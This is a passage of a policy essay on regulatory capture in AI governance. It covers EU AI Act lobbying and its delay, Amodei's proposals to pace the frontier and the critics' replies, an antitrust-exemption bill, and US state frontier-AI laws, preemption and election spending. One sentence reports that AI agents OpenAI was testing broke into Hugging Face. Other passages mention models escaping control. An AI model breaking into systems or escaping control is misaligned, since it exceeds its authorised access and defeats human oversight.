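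The change on discrimination is the best evidence of capture in the Act's history. Google and Microsoft requested a specific change, and the next draft included it. The change also runs against the law's stated aims, which is the test Carpenter proposes. Those aims include a high level of protection for fundamental rights, in a passage Birhane and colleagues quote, and freedom from discrimination is one of those rights. Google and Microsoft could reply that the earlier draft went beyond what the Act required of developers, and that discrimination remains illegal under other laws. But those laws mostly help people after the harm, while testing a model before release might prevent it.

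The American government pressed the Commission at the same time. In February 2025 Vice President Vance warned in Paris that European regulation could kill AI, and President Trump threatened tariffs on governments that taxed or fined American technology companies. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the US Mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. The letter became public in late April, about a month after participants had commented on the third draft, so the letter probably did not cause the change on discrimination. The threats in February may have made officials more willing to compromise, but the detailed wording suggests the companies' influence.

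Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. One, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and Google, Meta and Microsoft were paying members of another, the Centre for European Policy Studies. The consultants reportedly summarised participants' written comments, which would have given them some influence over what the drafters read. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. The two groups took the matter to the European Ombudswoman in June 2025, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

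The final code came out in July 2025, about two months late. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed it (EPR, *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*), and Chatham House says most major AI companies adhere to it. Meta refused to sign it.

### Seats on the standards committee

Private standards bodies write much of the detail for high-risk uses. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act the standard covers, so whoever writes the standard largely decides what compliance means. The EU has long used this method in areas such as machine safety and chemicals in toys. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) points out that the AI Act is the first law to use it for fundamental rights and fairness.

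The group identified 143 members of the responsible committee, JTC21. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55% of the total, while 9% represented civil society groups. Microsoft and IBM had four members each, and Microsoft representatives regularly led the German, British and Irish delegations. A multinational can also sit on several countries' national committees at once. Some interviewees recalled experts who backed the same point and seemed independent, but turned out to work for the same large companies.

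Who sits on the committee matters for questions that have no engineering answer, such as how much a hiring system's error rate may differ between men and women. But counting seats does not show whether any particular standard is too weak.

### The case for postponement

The standards meant to explain how to meet the high-risk duties were late, so companies would have had to comply from 2 August 2026 without them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a wider package of changes to digital law. The AI part became Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. The duties for stand-alone systems now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. According to National Law Review, these systems include those used in employment, education, credit assessment and policing. Systems built into regulated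 products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.

*Regulating AI Agents* calls the missing standards a key factor in the delay. The other main argument for delay was cost. O told the French hearing that founders spend money on lawyers and compliance staff, and that uncertainty over which of several overlapping laws applies is even worse than a strict rule. He still regretted the postponement of the high-risk duties, especially for products used by children, even though his new company sells AI for education and would have to comply. The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, said nobody had been able to give her a macroeconomic study of what the EU's data protection law had cost businesses, and O had none either. She had also heard in Brussels that the rewriting would probably create more legal uncertainty than it removed.

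### The claim that industry wrote the Omnibus

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compares the Commission's November proposal with the industry's lobbying papers. The trade associations CCIA and DigitalEurope had asked for a delay until at least 12 months after standards became available, and Meta wanted to pause the whole Act. Google asked for permission to use sensitive personal data to detect bias in all AI systems, not only high-risk ones, and the Commission proposed to widen the permission. Dot Europe, another association, wanted to end a registration duty for companies that judge their own systems not to be high-risk, and the Commission proposed to delete that duty.

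These parallels are good evidence that the Commission adopted positions the industry had taken, but not that the industry wrote the text. In one example from the data protection part of the package, the comparison shows that Google wanted companies to be allowed to refuse people's requests for their own data if answering took disproportionate effort. The Commission instead proposed letting companies refuse when people abused the right. The campaigners also conclude that insurers, rather than technology companies, probably had the decisive influence on a change to the rules on automated decisions. Parliament and the governments then amended the proposal. The adopted law sets fixed dates, where the trade associations had wanted the dates to depend on when standards appeared, and it adds new prohibited practices, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

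A fixed date matters because companies hold most of the seats on the standards committee. If duties began only once the standards were ready, those companies could postpone the law by working slowly. The campaigners' evidence does not show that they did so, and fairness is difficult to turn into a technical test.

Requests from companies and Washington do not by themselves explain why the Commission changed its position on delaying the Act, because both had been pressing throughout. The US Mission asked for a pause in the spring of 2025, and businesses were already asking for a delay when the code came out that July. The Commission ruled one out for the time being, IAPP reported, but four months later it proposed delaying the high-risk duties. The missing standards may explain the change, or the pressure may have worked slowly. Chatham House lists industry pressure, fear of an American backlash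 and anxiety about growth as separate causes of the EU's shift away from safety, without ranking them.

Member states also pursued their own aims. Negotiators exempted AI in machinery from double regulation after lobbying by the German chancellor, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. If that is right, a head of government sought relief for his country's manufacturers, who may or may not have asked for it.

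Whether the postponement harmed the public depends on what would have happened without it. Job applicants and students will wait at least 16 months longer for protections legislators had promised them, but rushed compliance without standards might have protected them poorly. Carpenter's test does not help here, because the same legislature that set the original aims also approved the delay. Missing standards can justify a delay, but they do not justify the proposal to end registration, because a company does not need a technical standard to enter its system in a public database. Without that entry, outsiders would find it hard to check whether the company had classified the system honestly.

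### The powers that remain

The Omnibus did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate a model, order its developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Orrick notes that the Omnibus also gives the AI Office a larger enforcement role.

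The Commission alone enforces the rules for models, so a developer cannot escape them by moving to a member state with a friendlier regulator. But this also means that the developer, its home government and Washington have only one institution to persuade. Trump's tariff threat applies to fines as well as taxes, so the Commission would have to weigh the harm to European exporters before it punished an American company. Weak enforcement could therefore undo rules that survived the negotiations, and it would be harder to detect than an amendment, because a decision not to open a case leaves no draft to compare.

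By early October 2026, the Commission had held these powers for only about two months, too short a time to judge how firmly it will use them. Meta, which did not sign the code, may be an early test. The Commission can check signatories' conduct against the code's measures, but it will have to assess Meta's compliance against the Act itself, which is much vaguer.

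## When leading AI companies ask to be regulated

Companies that lobbied on the EU's AI Act mostly wanted lighter obligations. In the United States, the heads of several leading developers have asked Congress to regulate their companies, and critics accuse them of using strict rules to seek regulatory capture.

In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability and withdraw the licence from companies that broke safety standards. He added that he did not want to slow down small start-ups or open-source projects. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had urged the European Commission not to treat its GPT-3 model as high-risk. The two positions are compatible, since Altman wanted licences only for more powerful systems. But he risked little by proposing an agency that Congress was nowhere near creating,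 whereas the EU was already drafting a law that would bind his company.

### Amodei's essay and Sacks's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a broader proposal on 12 September 2026, two months after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He wanted outside evaluators to work permanently inside each company, with desks, badges and laptops, and named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as a suitable group. He also wanted the leading companies to coordinate their pace. Competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, so he suggested that the government mediate their talks or at least enable them. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he called regulation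 the most effective method because it would also cover companies that refuse to cooperate.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been President Trump's AI adviser and now chairs his science and technology council, replied on X the next day. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints the post. Sacks told Amodei and Altman to go ahead and slow down, since their companies had a duopoly at the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He argued that liability for damage and customers' dislike of unpredictable products already gave them commercial reasons for caution. He accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law so that they could form a cartel, and of calling METR independent when it was "intertwined with Anthropic’s investors and staff". He wrote that if they did not simply slow down, it would show that "this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

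Either company can slow down alone, as Sacks says, but it may lose customers to a faster competitor, and the danger from that competitor would remain. He proposed that the two companies agree not to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in general. But an agreement between the two market leaders to withhold a product might break antitrust law. Liability is also a weak deterrent against a disaster that would cost more than the company could pay.

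Trump asked on 14 September when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Stigler would have replied that industry leaders ask for regulation that costs their rivals more than it costs them.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) followed up with principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists five: risk assessments before companies train or internally use advanced models, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, embedded evaluators, safety thresholds, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main stage of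 training for its next model by at least six weeks. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, thinks slowing down is not enough.

Sacks first accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" in October 2025, shortly after the company backed a Californian law requiring developers to be more open about safety. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone, as The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported. Sacks has financial interests too. According to tportal's *Trumpov kripto-AI car napao Anthropic, razlog je zanimljiv*, his firm invested in a start-up that makes AI tools for government contractors while he was advising the White House, although he and the firm say they have sold most of their AI holdings. Neither his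 interests nor Amodei's refute their arguments.

### Who can afford an audit

The charge that leading AI companies could use strict rules to capture regulation depends on fixed costs. As a hypothetical example, a safety audit that cost $5 million whatever the company's size would equal 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million and 25% for one with $20 million. The larger company could easily absorb the expense, while the smaller one might abandon its product.

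A size threshold can remove the smaller company's burden. If the duty starts at $500 million in revenue, the figure Illinois uses, the company with $20 million pays nothing. The burden then falls most heavily on companies just above the threshold. A company with $600 million would pay about 0.8% of its revenue, and one with $50 billion would pay 0.01%. This favors the larger company, but 0.8% is unlikely to drive anyone out of the market.

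The threshold helps less if compliance is much more expensive. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, a third of annual revenue for the company with $600 million. A law need not require spending on that scale, and lawmakers can also increase the requirements as a company grows. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would base audits on a developer's revenue and resources, according to WLRN.

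Thresholds based on model size apply to different companies. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, warns that if Congress ties approval to model size, "Anthropic clears the threshold and startups do not." But a start-up below the threshold would not need approval. The warning applies to companies that want to train large models before they have large revenues, including some that publish open weights, the trained parameters that let others run and modify a model.

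The AI Kill Switch Act, another bill from July, would create a problem for open-weight developers that money cannot solve. It would require companies developing advanced systems to keep some way of shutting them down, but a company cannot shut down copies that strangers are running on their own computers. A Townhall column describes Meta as the most exposed competitor because of its open models, yet puts the company's profit last year at over $60 billion. Meta could afford any plausible audit, but it could not comply with a shutdown duty for a model it had already given away. Whether that duty would be regulatory capture depends on how dangerous the model is and who pressed for the rule.

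Amodei's waiting period could help or hurt Anthropic, depending on who has to wait. Townhall estimates that Meta's open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If only the leaders had to wait 90 days, and made no progress meanwhile, their rivals could close about three-quarters of the gap. If everyone had to wait, the leaders would keep their lead.

In lobbying data from 1999 to 2020, the economists Luca Macedoni and Ariel Weinberger found that large firms favoured regulation more often than small ones. The fixed-cost argument predicts this pattern, but there are other possible reasons for it. A large firm may have more to lose from a scandal in its industry, or may already have the safeguards that a rule would require. The pattern also does not show whether the rules these firms supported were bad for the public.

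Exempting small firms does not stop large ones from shaping the rules that apply above the threshold. Metcalf argued in 2025 that existing proposals do not prevent companies from capturing AI safety rules. For instance, a leading developer could persuade an agency to adopt a test that its own models already pass.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

If companies must admit evaluators, the choice of evaluator matters a great deal. METR says that it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative objects that METR gets some funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, the sister of Dario Amodei.

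A Townhall column alleges similar ties between Anthropic's investors and campaigners. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a widely read warning about the dangers of AI. According to the column, the first three accounts to spread his post belonged to people whose groups receive money through a fund that directs donations from Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. Coxon had also held a scholarship from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, another investor. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round and Moskovitz took part, though the column says Moskovitz led it.

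Townhall concludes that Anthropic's owners fund the movement demanding its regulation. But Tallinn funded work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed, so he probably supported the company and the campaigners for the same reason. He may still profit from rules that favour Anthropic, and an evaluator may hesitate to criticise a company that its donors own shares in. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) makes a much stronger claim, that Anthropic and people close to it directly control the institutions that Amodei's regulation would rely on. Shared donors and family ties do not amount to control, but they are conflicts of interest that evaluators should disclose.

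Direct payment probably gives a company more influence than control over access alone. If The American Conservative's figure is right, Accenture would lose $200 million a year by displeasing Anthropic. METR would lose no fees, but Anthropic could still end METR's access unless a law guaranteed that access.

Evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. By October 2026, OpenAI had dismissed three employees, two of whom believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and disputed the two employees' account, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, the dismissals could make an embedded evaluator less useful, even if OpenAI had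 good grounds for them.

A government could choose the evaluators itself and pay them from a levy on developers. Under Amodei's November proposals, public agencies or organisations they license would carry out the mandatory tests. That would reduce the companies' influence over evaluators, but an administration could then favour friendly evaluators or use unfriendly ones against a company it disliked.

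### The antitrust exemption

Senators had drafted an antitrust exemption before Amodei wrote his essay. Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July 2026. Senator Jim Banks' press release, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. It quotes supporters as different as the Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, but Google is the only frontier developer among them. The coalition resembles those in Yandle's Bootleggers and Baptists theory, though its breadth is not evidence against the bill.

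The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) contains two exemptions. One lets companies exchange information and assistance about defined security risks, such as the theft of a model, its use to develop weapons, or a loss of human control over it. The other lets them agree to delay or limit the release, use, development or training of AI if the sole purpose is to reduce such risks. They must first send written notice to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division but do not need approval, and the government must keep the notice secret. The press release does not mention agreements to delay.

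The senators also promise in their release that the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing, market allocation, monopolisation and boycotts. In the bill's text, those prohibitions apply only to the exemption for sharing information. Agreements to delay have other safeguards. A company that relies on the exemption in court must prove that it acted in good faith and that any part of its conduct with another purpose was insubstantial. The attorney general can also seek an injunction against an agreement that would probably increase security risks overall.

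These safeguards would probably catch a plain price-fixing deal, but agreements with mixed motives are harder to police. Suppose two leading developers agree to withhold their models from a start-up because its security is poor. The agreement might prevent a theft, and it would also weaken a competitor. The start-up could sue, but it could not get the notice from the government to see what reason the developers had given.

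An existing antitrust exemption for defence work, Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, has stricter conditions. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* explains that the attorney general must find that an agreement is necessary for national defence and that no less restrictive alternative would reasonably suffice. The government must ordinarily publish the agreement, and the attorney general reports on its effects every year. Congress could attach similar conditions to agreements to slow AI development and keep only the dangerous technical details secret.

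Supporters of an antitrust exemption argue that legal doubt prevents even harmless cooperation. According to Just Security, the law is so unclear that company lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security problems, and small start-ups have even fewer resources for legal review. Current and former antitrust officials are sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", and Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that the law does not prohibit legitimate safety work. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) dismiss the industry's request as a ruse.

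The companies disagree about whether they need an antitrust exemption. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said his company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. But those talks seem to concern cooperation on safety, not a general slowdown. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* similarly says that the government's 2014 cybersecurity guidance supports sharing technical warnings but does not necessarily settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development. An exemption limited to technical warnings would therefore leave Amodei's main legal problem unsolved, and extending it to slowdowns would introduce most of the risk of a cartel.

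The exemption's best chance of passing was probably the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow version in the bill earlier in the year. But MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported that by early November the Senate had not begun debating the bill on the floor.

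### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on what he calls "super intelligence". The accord says each company should monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check those controls, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee all of this. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised these terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable.

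Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. In practice, each company can choose its own auditor and negotiate what the auditor examines. A developer with something to hide could pick a lenient auditor without breaking the accord.

The heads of Microsoft and AMD, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and executives from Palantir attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. No start-up, university or consumer group signed either. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could later become law. Smaller companies might then have to follow rules written by their largest competitors. The signatories could also write standards that require them to change very little, and use those standards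 to argue against stricter legislation. While the accord remains voluntary, capture by weak rules is the more likely danger.

### Telling sincere support from self-serving support

Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei truly believe their warnings. He quoted the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincerely worried but calls the company's mission hypocritical because Anthropic still builds the technology. Sincerity does not rule out capture, because someone who fears AI may still prefer the version of a rule that suits their own company, perhaps without noticing.

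A company's support for a rule is more convincing when the rule would cost it more than it would cost its rivals. Anthropic's six-week delay is somewhat convincing because no law required it, but outsiders cannot tell how much business the company lost. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also opposes broad preemption, a national law that would override state laws. A company that only wanted one cheap national rule would probably welcome preemption. However, Townhall observes that Amodei's first essay never mentions product liability, which grows with the harm a product does and so could cost a market leader far more than an audit. The omission does not show that he opposes liability, but a company that backed audits while lobbying against liability would look self-serving.

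Public essays are weaker evidence than private requests to lawmakers, such as the paper OpenAI sent to the European Commission in 2022. Congress could learn a lot by requiring companies to publish the amendments they propose.

OpenAI has supported the FRONTIER Act, proposed by Obernolte and Trahan, but changes to the bill may soon test that support. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan began reworking the bill after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and may advance it without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict, expand the reporting of safety incidents, and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. The disclosure and audit duties would fall mainly on frontier developers. If OpenAI withdrew its support, it might have sound objections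 to the new text, but it would need to explain why it had preferred the milder version.

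## US states, federal preemption and AI election money

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a safety law for developers of frontier AI, while Congress has passed none. Each state can legislate without the others' permission, so American federalism is a practical test of decentralised governance, though an imperfect one because Congress can override every state at once.

### Fifty legislatures to win over

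An industry that wants no rules has to defeat them in every state that considers them, because one state's law can set an example for others. Suppose companies have an 80% chance of stopping a safety bill in any one state. If five states consider such bills and the results are independent, the chance of stopping all five is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. In practice the results are not independent, because legislators copy one another, which helps whichever side wins first.

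Companies sometimes fail to stop state AI laws. CCIA, one of the trade associations that wanted to delay the EU's AI Act, asked Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont to veto a broad AI bill. He signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

A company that wants a favourable law also needs only one state to pass it first. In February 2026 an Illinois senator introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). A developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would be liable for critical harms only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly, not through ordinary carelessness.

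State legislators generally have fewer staff than members of Congress, and some meet only briefly. Texas holds a regular session of 140 days every two years. When Illinois considered requiring safety audits, the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, talked to House legal staff, and a working group of lawmakers researched whether anyone could carry out the audits, CBS News reported in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Lawyers and legislators can find out whether auditors exist, but they are poorly placed to check a developer's claims about its models.

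Companies can also pressure a state by threatening to move jobs to another. The threat probably works less well for AI models than for data centres, because a developer that moves its offices still wants to sell its models in the state it left. Illinois's disclosure duty covers any large developer that deploys a frontier model there, wherever it is based.

### From California's veto to Illinois's audits

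California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than $100 million and more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, dropped a proposed new regulator and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred, partly in response to Anthropic.

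Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. He objected that it singled out large, expensive models regardless of how risky their uses were. OpenAI had made a similar argument to the European Commission two years earlier, but Newsom may have found it persuasive on its merits.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 with much lighter duties. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law also requires reports on new models, gives developers 15 days to report serious safety incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require a shutdown capability or audits, although an earlier draft would have required annual audits from 2030.

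New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The industry lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments dropped the prohibition, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought the text close to California's. New York kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added an office to oversee developers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

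Illinois then adopted the same template and added mandatory independent audits. Its SB 315 passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the text that the Senate passed, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent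 duty in California or New York.

The audit is weaker than it sounds because it checks compliance with the act, which largely means following a framework that the developer wrote, so a company can pass by setting modest goals. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, although neither may have a financial interest in the other and the payment cannot depend on the result. The company may redact trade secrets and security details before the state sees the report. Fines cannot exceed $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, $3 million is 0.006% of revenue, whereas the EU could fine the same company up to 3%, or $1.5 billion.

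Illinois legislators also amended their bill after requests and recommendations from the state's emergency management agency, the campaign group Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). They postponed the main duties from 2027 to 2028 and clarified that the act creates no civil liability. They also specified who could be an auditor, after the Senate's Republican leader complained that nothing would stop his next-door neighbour from being one. Because so many parties asked for changes, it is hard to attribute any particular change to Anthropic.

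The American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, objected that audits would be too expensive for firms with few or no lawyers, although the revenue threshold exempts such firms. Its director, Jeremy Kudon, had a better point about the definition of a frontier model, which counts the computing power used in both the original training and any later modification. A start-up that adapted a very large open model might therefore have to publish transparency reports and report incidents.

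Kudon also complained that the audits broke a principle that all three states would follow the same framework. Industry lobbyists had been urging legislators to use a shared framework to create a de facto national standard. If every state copies the first one, companies need to win only the first negotiation, and most of the protection of having many legislatures disappears. Jon Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, worries that these modest requirements could become the long-term norm. Illinois departed from the template despite the industry's objections, and Massachusetts may go further, with a state Senate proposal that would require outside evaluations every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the companies disagree about the proposal.

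### Washington's attempts to override the states

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Republicans first tried to use this power in Trump's 2025 tax and spending bill, which at one stage contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was instrumental in defeating it, according to the Associated Press's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). She had a local law to defend, because Tennessee had recently passed one protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. A second attempt, in the annual defence bill, also failed.

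Trump then turned to the executive branch, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to fight state AI laws in court. States whose AI rules the administration considered too burdensome would also lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. A president can direct federal agencies in this way, but an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) sets out the objections of Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center. Butler's group also disputes a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules already override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict, and no court has settled the question.

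Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act, which regulated high-risk uses of AI, before a court could rule on it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had sued to stop the law, and Clubic's *L'IA provoque un bras de fer inédit entre Washington et les États* (2026) reported that the Justice Department joined the case. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. Butler's group said it removed many important safety and testing requirements. Polis had expressed doubts about the original when he signed it, and legislators had already postponed it once, so the lawsuit may only have hastened the change. Even so, a state facing both a wealthy company and the federal government has good reason to compromise.

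In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Republican leaders hoped to attach preemption to popular bills on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. In June, Obernolte and Trahan instead proposed a draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, but left them free to regulate how people use the models. In exchange, the largest developers would have faced audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

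Unions and consumer groups rejected the draft, and 36 state attorneys general opposed any broad preemption. The narrower FRONTIER Act followed in July. It would have stopped states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan began rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. Congress had not passed any of these proposals by 1 December 2026.

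### One national rule or fifty

Supporters of preemption argue that differing state laws raise costs and slow innovation. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, and its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. More than 90% of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, an estimate that depends on CCIA's own assumptions, so the total is a poor measure of compliance costs.

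The three frontier laws are very similar in scope and substance apart from Illinois's audits, according to DLA Piper (2026), so they are a poor example of a patchwork. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. Illinois will accept compliance with an equivalent federal law, provided that law requires independent audits. The complaint about a patchwork is stronger for rules on hiring, chatbots and privacy, which vary more and affect many small companies that use AI but don't develop it.

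A few states can also end up setting AI rules for the whole country. California, New York and Illinois have about 20% of the country's people but, by lawmakers' estimates, about 40% of its AI market, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Developers are unlikely to build separate safety programmes for those states, so residents of the other 47 live with rules made by legislators they cannot vote out. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the result essentially a national framework. Illinois itself does not let its cities regulate frontier models.

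Whether preemption weakens protection depends on what replaces the state laws. The 2025 moratorium would have freed companies from state rules without setting a federal safety standard. The June 2026 draft had more frequent audits and much larger fines than Illinois's law, but it relied on a single regulator. If a company later persuaded Congress to cut that regulator's budget, states could not have filled the gap while the freeze lasted.

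Trahan's approach, which lawyers call floor preemption, would reduce this risk because a state could always add stricter rules. Companies would get a common minimum, but rules could still differ between states. Someone would also have to decide which law is stricter when, for instance, a state requires faster incident reports but weaker audits than federal law does.

### What the super PACs spent

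A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025, the month after the Senate rejected the moratorium. It wants light national regulation in place of state laws. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the network raised $125 million in its first five months. Its largest named donors were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, along with Andreessen Horowitz and its founders.

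A rival group, Public First Action, supports candidates who want more government oversight of AI. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that the group had raised $80 million, about half of it from Anthropic.

Leading the Future and Public First had their most expensive contest in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June 2026. Alex Bores, the state legislator behind the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Bores lost even though Public First spent nearly twice as much, so it is hard to say that Leading the Future's money decided the race. Other legislators may still have learned that sponsoring an AI law can attract an $8 million campaign against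 them.

Over the whole election, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and backed 48 candidates for Congress. At least 41 of them won, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit published its count. Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future's candidates had a higher success rate (85%, compared with 59% for Public First's), but many of them were in safe seats.

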